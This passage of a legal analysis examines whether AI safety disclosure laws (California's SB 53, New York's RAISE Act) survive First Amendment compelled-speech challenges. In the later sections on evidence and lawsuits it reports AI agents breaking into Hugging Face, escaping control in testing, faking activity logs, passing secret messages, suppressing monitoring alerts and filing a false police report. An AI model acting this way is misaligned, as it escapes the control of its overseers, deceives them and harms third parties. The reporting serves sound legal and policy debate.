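The Ninth Circuit let the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting requirements proceed. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion, quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), compared the emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may be a sign of lower returns for investors. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations, and don't require it to accept blame or endorse the state's climate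 policy. It applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied, and found that the requirements would probably pass. California had studies showing that companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report them.

California had also argued that the reports would prevent misleading claims by companies that advertise themselves as green, but the court rejected this argument. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that it did so for lack of evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

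The Scope 3 reports fared worse. They concern what other people do, so the majority thought they were too weakly linked to the company's own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech. They probably failed strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect the data from suppliers and customers or use industry averages, and the court did not think either method was accurate enough to justify the burden. The state could also have encouraged voluntary reports or made its own estimates.

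SB 261 failed for a different reason. A truck maker writing that report would have to predict whether legislators will tax diesel, whether someone will sue over its emissions, and whether customers will turn against it. It would also have to say how its business should change in response. The court reasoned that, unlike a factual report of past emissions, this would make companies express predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed. It held that SB 261 compels noncommercial speech and probably fails strict scrutiny in its entirety.

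All three judges agreed about SB 261. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). Bennett had also joined the 2024 opinions against the social media reports and the children's risk assessments. The part of the ruling most useful to California therefore rests on the votes of Nguyen and a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn, and another panel or the full court might disagree.

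The decision settles only which claims are likely to succeed. It sends the case back to the trial court, partly to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. A petition asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal was generally due around November 23. The Dispute Index's page on the case, updated November 23, lists no petition.

### The duties in SB 53

These cases make it possible to examine SB 53 one duty at a time. The most important factors are whether a duty requires the developer to state a fact or make a forecast, whether the developer or the state chooses the terms, and who can read the result.

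| Duty | Fact or forecast? | Whose terms? | Who reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Fact: release date, languages, intended uses | The state's list of simple items | The public |
| Frontier AI framework | Fact about procedures, with some judgment about which capabilities are dangerous | The developer's methods, on the state's ten subjects | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Test results are facts; conclusions about harm are forecasts | The developer's tests, the state's definition of catastrophic risk | The public |
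| Summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly forecast | The developer's tests, the state's definition | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident reports | Mostly fact | The state's definition of an incident | The Office of Emergency Services or another authority |
| Ban on misleading statements | Either | The developer's own words | No report required |

The basic transparency report is the easiest requirement to defend. A customer choosing a model would want to know its release date and which languages it supports, and a developer can disclose these facts without stating an opinion.

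### Publishing a safety framework

Most of a framework describes what the developer does. A sentence such as "we test every model for hacking skills before release, and the head of security must approve the results" states a fact about the developer's operations, like a store's returns policy. Because the developer must also follow its framework, the document is partly a set of internal rules, like a factory's written safety plan.

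The clause on thresholds is a harder case. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", even if its executives think AI catastrophes are science fiction. It could set a threshold that no model will reach for decades, and say so. But it would still have to answer a question it considers foolish, in terms the state chose. X won its case partly because California had forced it to describe its policies using the state's categories.

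California answers that its categories are much less vague than "extremism" or "misinformation". A company reveals something about its politics when it defines extremism, but very little when it explains how it would find out whether its model could help kill more than 50 people.

A challenger could still argue that a framework isn't commercial speech. In *Sanchez*, the emissions figures qualified as commercial speech because investors use them. A business customer might read a framework before buying access to a model, but SB 53 is mainly meant to protect people who may never buy anything from the developer. If a court required a close connection to a sale, most of the framework might not qualify. I expect the descriptive parts would survive anyway, because they are much more like factual reports of a company's own operations than like the reports SB 261 requires.

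### Publishing risk assessments

Risk assessment summaries, which a large developer must publish by the time it releases a model, are the part of SB 53 most exposed to a compelled speech challenge, because they combine measurements with predictions. Suppose a developer tests its model on 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The model gets 120 right, and a group of specialists averages 80. Those numbers are facts about the developer's product, and another evaluator could check them using the same questions.

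The developer must then decide what the scores mean for catastrophic risk. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would also need materials, practical skill and time, and could fail at any stage. Whether the model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths depends on all of that, so the conclusion the developer publishes is a forecast, and two honest experts could disagree about it after reading the same score.

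A developer would compare this conclusion to the predictions in SB 261. California could reply that the statute asks only for a summary of assessments the developer has already made under its own framework, and that a company's past conclusion is itself a fact. But the same argument would apply to SB 261, since a company's view of climate risk is also a fact about the company. California would have a better defense if it read "results" as mainly meaning test results, which would make the duty much more like reporting emissions figures.

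### Filing summaries of internal use

The summaries of internal-use risk go only to the Office of Emergency Services. Like reports of Scope 1 emissions, they concern the developer's own operations, but they are mostly forecasts. For example, a developer might estimate how likely it is that an AI agent working on the company's code could get around the people supervising it.

Confidentiality gives the state only limited help, because the reports on risks to children were confidential too. It also makes the commercial speech argument harder to make, since nobody decides whether to buy or invest based on a document that only an emergency agency reads.

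Other courts, however, have been less strict about private filings, and it would be strange if these faced a harder test than public ones. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had reached charities. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator, partly because the regulator would be the only audience. Both cases involved financial facts, while a risk summary contains more opinion.

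The donor case suggests that it would matter whether the state uses the information it collects. California lost partly because it had demanded donor lists from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. If the Office of Emergency Services never reads the summaries, a developer will argue that the state didn't need them. The comparison is imperfect, since the Supreme Court was protecting donors who feared harassment, and an AI company has no similar group to protect.

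### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are much safer from a compelled speech challenge because they describe events that have happened. If a model's weights leak and someone is injured as a result, the developer gives the date and a short, plain description of the incident. Airlines and drug companies have made comparable reports for decades.

A developer must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which takes some judgment. The judgment is usually easy, but it is harder for deception, which a developer has to report only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent deletes a log file and then tells its supervisor that the file never existed, engineers might disagree about whether this was a dangerous attempt to avoid monitoring or a bug. A company that reports it has to take the more alarming view in its report.

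A court could uphold the incident duty generally and still have doubts about that clause. But the clause is narrow, the report isn't public, and the developer can describe what happened in its own words.

### The ban on misleading statements

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't compel anyone to speak. A related provision forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. This provision is straightforward, because a company that promises to run a test and then skips it has said something false about its own conduct.

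Statements about risk are less straightforward because they might appear in an advertisement, where the state can forbid misleading claims, or in a chief executive's essay about the future of AI, which may not be commercial speech. Falsehood alone doesn't remove protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a man who lied about having won the Medal of Honor could not be punished under a law aimed at such lies. Even with SB 53's good-faith exception, an executive who has to prove that an essay was reasonable may write more cautiously.

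The ban also makes the reporting duties more burdensome. A company that dislikes making predictions about catastrophe can't stay silent, and if it predicts too confidently, the Attorney General may accuse it of misleading the public. The result in *Sanchez* also suggests that if California defends the required reports as a cure for misleading claims about AI safety, it will need examples of developers making such claims.

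### The developer's own product

California can best distinguish SB 53 from SB 261 by arguing that SB 53, like a warning label, concerns how a company's product might affect the outside world, while SB 261 concerns how the outside world might affect a company. The developer built the model, controls access to it before release and knows more about it than anyone else.

A challenger would reply by citing Scope 3 emissions, which include exhaust from the trucks a manufacturer sells. The Ninth Circuit treated those emissions as other people's conduct because customers drive the trucks, even though the manufacturer designed the engines. Similarly, a model that explains how to make a nerve agent harms nobody until a user makes one. On this reasoning, the weapons prong resembles Scope 3, while the prong on evading control is closer to Scope 1 because the model evades control without a customer's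 help.

The comparison is good but incomplete, because an AI developer can test its model in its own offices without any user data, while a truck maker has to find out or guess how far thousands of strangers drove. That removes the accuracy problem that troubled the court, but the developer still has to predict what a terrorist would do with the model's answers.

A disclosure requirement can be open to a First Amendment challenge even when it concerns the company's own product. Whether a product contains PFAS, long-lasting substances known as forever chemicals, is a plainly factual question. But in September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring labels on products intentionally made with them, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

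New York may be in a better position than California because its federal courts follow the Second Circuit. In 2009, that court applied *Zauderer* and upheld a New York City rule that made chain restaurants post calorie counts on menus. The restaurants didn't dispute the numbers but objected to the suggestion that calories matter more than other facts about food. A developer that objects to New York's emphasis on catastrophic risk would be making a similar complaint, although a calorie count, unlike a risk assessment, involves no forecast.

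### Measurement and choice of methods

California can also point out that AI evaluators can measure results, such as how many practice networks a model broke into and how long it took, while companies cannot run tests to find out what climate legislation will look like in the next decade.

The challenger replies that the tests measure a model's skill, not the risk of catastrophe that the law requires developers to assess. A model that breaks into nine of ten practice networks may still fail against a real bank, where people are watching for intruders, so the developer has to use its judgment to infer the real-world risk from the test results.

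Still, American law has long required forecasts of industrial disasters. Federal rules from the 1990s require many chemical plants to calculate how far a toxic cloud would travel in a worst-case accident and include the result in a plan they file with the government. The result is a prediction about an event that may never happen, and it depends on assumptions about the weather. But it concerns the plant's own tanks, and engineers have agreed methods for calculating it. AI evaluation has fewer agreed methods, so the analogy should get stronger as the field develops them.

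SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and wording, so they can't easily complain, as X did, that they must speak in the state's language. But the more freedom a developer has, the more its report reflects its own opinions. In the case about children's services, the court objected that California was vague about harm and left the question to companies. If a state prescribed one standard test and asked only for the score, reports would be more factual, but developers would lose the flexibility they wanted.

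The challenger's remaining argument is that AI risk is now as political as climate change. People disagree sharply about whether a model could ever cause a catastrophe, and a company may not want to endorse the idea. The strength of this argument depends largely on which risk a court considers. Few people would call it controversial that nerve agents kill, but there is much more disagreement about whether an AI system might evade human control. The prong on evading control may therefore produce the most contested reports, even though it looks least like a regulation of information.

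### Testing without publishing

If a state required developers only to test their models on a simulated power grid before release, they would not have to tell anyone the results, so a challenger would have little basis for a compelled speech claim. Drug companies run trials under similar requirements. A challenger could still object to the cost of testing, or argue that testing a model's answers burdens the answers themselves.

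SB 53 doesn't impose the testing duty quite as directly. But if a court blocked the published summaries, a large developer could in principle still have to carry out the assessments in its framework, though the public would learn less.

A duty to assess can raise a compelled speech question because an assessment usually ends in writing. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned California's online child safety law, the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to the duty to create reports, before anyone in government had asked to see them. But those reports had to include the companies' opinions about harmful content and a plan to reduce it. A rule that made a developer keep the transcript of a hacking test would require only a record of what happened.

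Consider four versions of the same rule for a model that might help with cyberattacks:

1. The developer must run the test.
2. It must also keep the raw results.
3. It must give those results to a state agency on request.
4. It must publish its view of whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

The compelled speech claim is weakest against the duty to run the test and strongest against the duty to publish a view. A duty to hand over raw results would raise some First Amendment question under the children's case, but the results are factual and the developer wouldn't have to interpret them. Such a duty also resembles the court's suggestion that California could have asked X for removed posts without asking why X removed them.

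Raw results have a disadvantage for safety, because an agency that receives 10,000 pages of transcripts may not know which pages show a danger, while the developer's engineers probably do. Publication also has value, because outside researchers can notice a weak test that an agency missed. But full transcripts of a successful weapons test would be dangerous to publish, so on that subject the public may be able to safely read only a summary by the developer, which requires the developer's judgment.

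## Who could sue, and would the laws survive heightened scrutiny?

No First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known as of early December 2026. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and some of the companies it covers have supported it. A developer or trade group could sue in federal court to block a duty before it is enforced. An attorney general could also sue a developer in state court, and the developer could raise the First Amendment as a defense.

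### Suing before the state does

A developer can challenge a law without first breaking it. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an advocacy group contest an Ohio law against false campaign statements because the group planned to repeat a disputed claim and faced a credible threat of enforcement. A large AI developer could probably show such a threat, since each violation of SB 53 can cost it up to $1 million. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, also mentions that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. A smaller frontier developer would have more trouble showing a threat, because SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to it.

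The most likely plaintiff is a company like xAI. In December 2025, xAI sued California over its training data law, which the company called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In April 2026, it sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims: compelled speech, content and viewpoint discrimination, a burden on users' speech, vagueness, unequal treatment, and interference with interstate commerce. A complaint against SB 53 could make most of the same claims, though the viewpoint claim would be weaker.

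OpenAI is an unlikely plaintiff. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has also backed the New York and Illinois laws. None of this would bar it from suing, but the state would cite its statements of support against it.

A trade group can sue on behalf of members who would rather stay out of the case. Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reported that NetChoice had sued New York over mental health warnings on social media. To sue for its members, a group must show that at least one of them could sue, that the case fits the group's purpose, and that the court doesn't need each member to take part. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice failed the last condition for one of its claims against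 a California law on addictive feeds, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. A trade group challenging an AI safety law might face the same problem, because developers' risk assessments also differ.

Who sues also affects who benefits from a win. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts generally can't block a law for people who aren't part of the case. If xAI alone won an order blocking SB 53, Google and Anthropic would still have to comply with the law.

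### Raising the First Amendment as a defense

A developer that waits for the state to sue may lose its choice of court. Federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once a state enforcement case is under way, so a California judge would decide the First Amendment question first. The developer also couldn't use California's procedure for quickly dismissing suits that target speech, because it doesn't apply when the Attorney General sues to enforce the law on the public's behalf.

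In an early accusation under SB 53, a nongovernmental watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied, which disputes the alleged violation but not the law's validity.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's loss of control, suing OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each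 violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt. The law could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in its published framework, the same failure could violate SB 53.

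OpenAI's response on the day of the filing raised no speech defense. A spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The First Amendment would be of limited use to the company, because leaving a test environment badly guarded is conduct by any ordinary definition. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safeguards, and there OpenAI could argue that some of its statements were opinions or weren't commercial speech.

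Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed a more ambitious case, asking a court to halt further development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so the groups may lack standing. If the case proceeds, the companies would have a much stronger speech argument than they have against SB 53, because an order to stop building models would keep harmless answers from the public along with dangerous ones.

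### What the federal government has done

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The department created it in January. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is close to the argument against SB 53. Commerce's review was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

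None of this suspends a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Commerce must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must then block the law.

The Justice Department's known interventions so far concern other states. It joined xAI's Colorado case with the court's permission two weeks after xAI sued, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block noted that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force, so the task force's role is unclear. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July, which makes a ruling on xAI's speech claims unlikely. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification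 tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes a separate group, formed in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement rather than to sue states.

In Colorado, xAI argued that a model is protected expression, while the Justice Department argued that the law forced companies to make decisions based on race, sex and religion, according to LexisNexis (2026). One reason for the difference may be that a 1964 civil rights statute lets the department join private suits about unequal treatment of that kind, and it has no similar statute for speech. SB 53 doesn't classify anyone by race or sex, so the department couldn't reuse its Colorado argument. It could support a developer's speech case with a statement like the one in Minnesota, or bring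 its own case under the Commerce Clause.

Observers disagree about how vulnerable the frontier laws are to legal challenge. FEE, a free-market group, thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are especially vulnerable to challenge by the task force because they require risk assessments, security protocols and incident reports. Akerman, a law firm, points out that the Illinois law, which uses the same template, doesn't tell developers what their models should say, as Colorado's law had tried to do. On speech, Akerman's argument is stronger, because the administration's main complaint about Colorado was that the state was making companies change their models' answers.

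### Why a challenger would attack one duty

*Moody v. NetChoice* also made it harder to strike down a whole statute. A *facial challenge* asks a court to invalidate a law entirely, while an *as-applied challenge* asks only for protection in the plaintiff's own situation. NetChoice and another trade group had brought facial challenges to the Florida and Texas laws, but the arguments had focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court said that judges first had to work out everything the laws covered (perhaps including direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services), then decide which applications violated the First Amendment and compare them with the lawful ones. A law fails on its face only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its "plainly legitimate sweep".

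A developer that asked a court to strike down all of SB 53 would probably lose, even if the judge accepted its free speech argument about chatbots' answers on chemistry. The judge would also have to consider how companies secure model weights, report injuries, treat whistleblowers and assess agents that can hack, and most of these have little to do with speech.

The comparison changes if the developer challenges a single duty. When the Ninth Circuit considered California's law on children's online services, it could rule on the risk reports as a whole because every covered company had to give the same kind of opinion. A developer could similarly argue that every published conclusion about catastrophic risk is a compelled forecast, but it would have to address the difference between forecasts about hacking and those about weapons advice.

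An as-applied challenge could be even narrower. A developer might object only to counting its chatbot's written answers under the weapons prong. It would have to give the court evidence such as what the evaluators asked, what the chatbot answered, and which lawful answers the company removed as a result. Some companies would rather bear the law's burden than show that evidence to a judge.

### What would be left of the law

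A court that strikes down one clause must decide whether the rest of the law can survive, a question called *severability*. California courts ask whether they can remove the clause cleanly, whether the remaining provisions still work, and whether the legislature would have adopted them alone. New York courts also ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest. The California test would probably produce these results for SB 53.

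| Clause struck down | What would probably remain |
|---|---|
| Published conclusions about catastrophic risk | Published test results, frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
| Weapons prong, for written answers | The same duties for unsupervised crimes, loss of control and physical work on weapons |
| Entire definition of catastrophic risk | Basic transparency reports, and reports of injuries after weight theft or loss of control |
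| Revenue threshold | Uncertain, because removing it would put the heavier duties on small companies that the legislature meant to spare |

Severability can also leave a successful challenger worse off. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a federal ban on robocalls that exempted calls to collect government-backed debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption made the law content-based, then removed the exemption and left the ban in place. A developer that attacked SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information could get the same result. Its model's textbook answers would then count as risks, so the developer would have more to assess.

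### The evidence for the state's interest

If a developer persuades a court to apply heightened scrutiny to one of these duties, the state will mostly have to show that the danger is real and that the law addresses it, since nobody will seriously deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. Intermediate scrutiny requires less proof, but the state still can't rely on conjecture.

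California can draw on considerable evidence from 2026. In its complaint against OpenAI, the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The research nonprofit METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as Bonta noted in his complaint.

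Other companies have had incidents too. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, lists unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to Philadelphia's police.

Nearly all of this evidence is about what AI agents do, so it supports the prongs on unsupervised crime and loss of control much better than the weapons prong. The false police report did consist of words, but the agent sent it without anyone asking it to. None of these incidents shows that a chatbot can teach a novice to make a nerve agent.

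A state would need a different kind of study for that, such as one in which evaluators give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The companies' own warnings help a little. The four groups cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, which includes the possibility of a large biological attack. A court would take such a warning seriously because it comes from a chief executive whose company sells the product, but it is a prediction and doesn't measure what any model can explain.

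The incidents were also much smaller than the catastrophes in SB 53. The Hugging Face attackers reached five customer datasets. California would argue that it doesn't have to wait for a hospital network to go down. *Humanitarian Law Project* supports acting early, although courts may defer less to a state legislature than the Supreme Court did to Congress in that case. Courts may also give less weight to evidence that appeared after SB 53 became law in 2025.

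### Gaps in coverage

A challenger would next point to dangers that SB 53 leaves out. Such gaps can suggest that a state's stated reason isn't its real one, or that the law does too little good to justify the burden. The California law in *Brown* restricted violent video games but left children free to buy violent books and watch violent cartoons.

SB 53 has several gaps of this kind. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk, and neither does a company that distills a dangerous model cheaply. The gap for biology-only models is the hardest for the state to defend. California requires an assessment of a chatbot that can describe a virus but not of a specialized system that can design one, so a challenger could argue that the law singles out models that produce language.

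California has a reasonable answer. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money, though their committees could still ask. The Court said a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once. Only four of the five justices who upheld the rule applied strict scrutiny, which may be why the Court leaves this case out when it counts the laws that have survived it. California could explain its distinctions without relying on dislike of anyone's message. It could say that a general chatbot reaches millions of people with no training, while a biology model is useful mainly to someone who already runs a laboratory, and it could justify the revenue threshold by the cost of compliance.

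A court should be more reluctant to count the exclusion for public information against California. The exclusion exempts some dangerous text, but the state could cover that text only by burdening more speech.

July's attack is better evidence for a challenger, because the law's reporting rules did not cover the most prominent AI incident of the year. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. But the gap is in the definition of a critical safety incident, and has little bearing on whether developers should publish risk assessments before release. The state could close it by requiring reports of break-ins that injure nobody, without regulating what a chatbot may say.

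### Publishing a risk summary

Large developers' duty to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments is the most vulnerable to a compelled speech challenge. It applies even to a large model that is good at poetry but bad at chemistry. This is overreach in the sense that the model was never dangerous, but nobody could know that before the assessment, and the summary can be short if there is nothing to report.

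Under intermediate scrutiny, California would mainly have to show that publication advances its interest. AI reporting laws are too new for it to have studies like the ones that helped it in the climate case. The gap between the 80 incidents OpenAI admitted and the 27 it disclosed would help, because it suggests that companies don't volunteer everything they know. The part of the summary that reports test results would probably survive. It's less clear whether the developer's conclusion about how likely a catastrophe is would survive, because California would need to explain what the public learns from that opinion that it couldn't learn from the results.

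Under strict scrutiny, a challenger could propose at least three less restrictive methods:

- **Confidential filing.** SB 53 already uses this for summaries of internal-use risk, so California can hardly call it impractical. Outside researchers would lose the chance to spot a weak test, but the state could publish its own account of what it received.
- **Government testing.** A state agency could test each model itself and announce the results in its own words. It would need access to unreleased models, expensive computing power, and specialists whom the companies are also trying to hire.
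- **Liability after harm.** The state could let victims sue and leave developers to decide what to say in advance.

Liability is the weakest of these alternatives. The four groups report that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its public offering, warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages would come too late for the victims and would often go unpaid. A developer could cite California's suit against OpenAI as proof that the state can act under ordinary consumer law without special reporting rules. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which is a reason to require reports before anything goes wrong.

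Confidential filing is a harder alternative for the state to dismiss. It would give the agency everything in the public summary without making the developer tell the public something the developer may not believe. The published conclusion would therefore probably fail strict scrutiny, much as the climate forecasts did. The test results have a better chance of surviving, but California would have to prove that outsiders catch errors the agency would miss.

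### Barring a release

No state's frontier law now bars the release of a dangerous model, so the best example of such a bar is the one in the first version of the RAISE Act. That bar burdened far more speech than a reporting requirement does, because a model that can't be released can't answer anyone's questions. A toxicologist who relied on the model for lawful work would lose all of its answers, not just the few dangerous ones.

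But the ban on release was also more closely connected to the harm. It applied only where release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it wouldn't have covered the harmless poetry model. The three alternatives to publication don't replace it. New York would learn from confidential filing and government testing that a model was dangerous, but the developer could still release it, and liability would begin only after people had died.

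For an agent that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, the ban would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The state could point to the 2026 incidents, and it would be restricting the agent for what it does. For a chatbot that explains weapons, the outcome depends on whether something short of a ban would work. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around Massachusetts abortion clinics under intermediate scrutiny because the state hadn't seriously tried less intrusive measures. New York would have to show that filters, identity checks, or access limited to vetted laboratories couldn't reduce the risk enough. The original act helped the state here because it allowed developers to release a model if such measures made it reasonably safe.

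Strict scrutiny would be much harder for New York to satisfy. The state would need evidence that the particular model gave significant help with a weapon, that the help wasn't available elsewhere, and that evaluators had got past the model's safeguards. The act required none of these findings. Its only standard was the word "unreasonable", which a court might find too loose for a rule that can block an entire model. The state's case would be strongest if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because the developer then couldn't rely on its own filters.

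A law that required a license to release a model would face further objections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment as possible grounds for challenging model licenses. A developer denied a license could therefore challenge the agency's procedure or reasoning without having to persuade a judge that its model produces speech.
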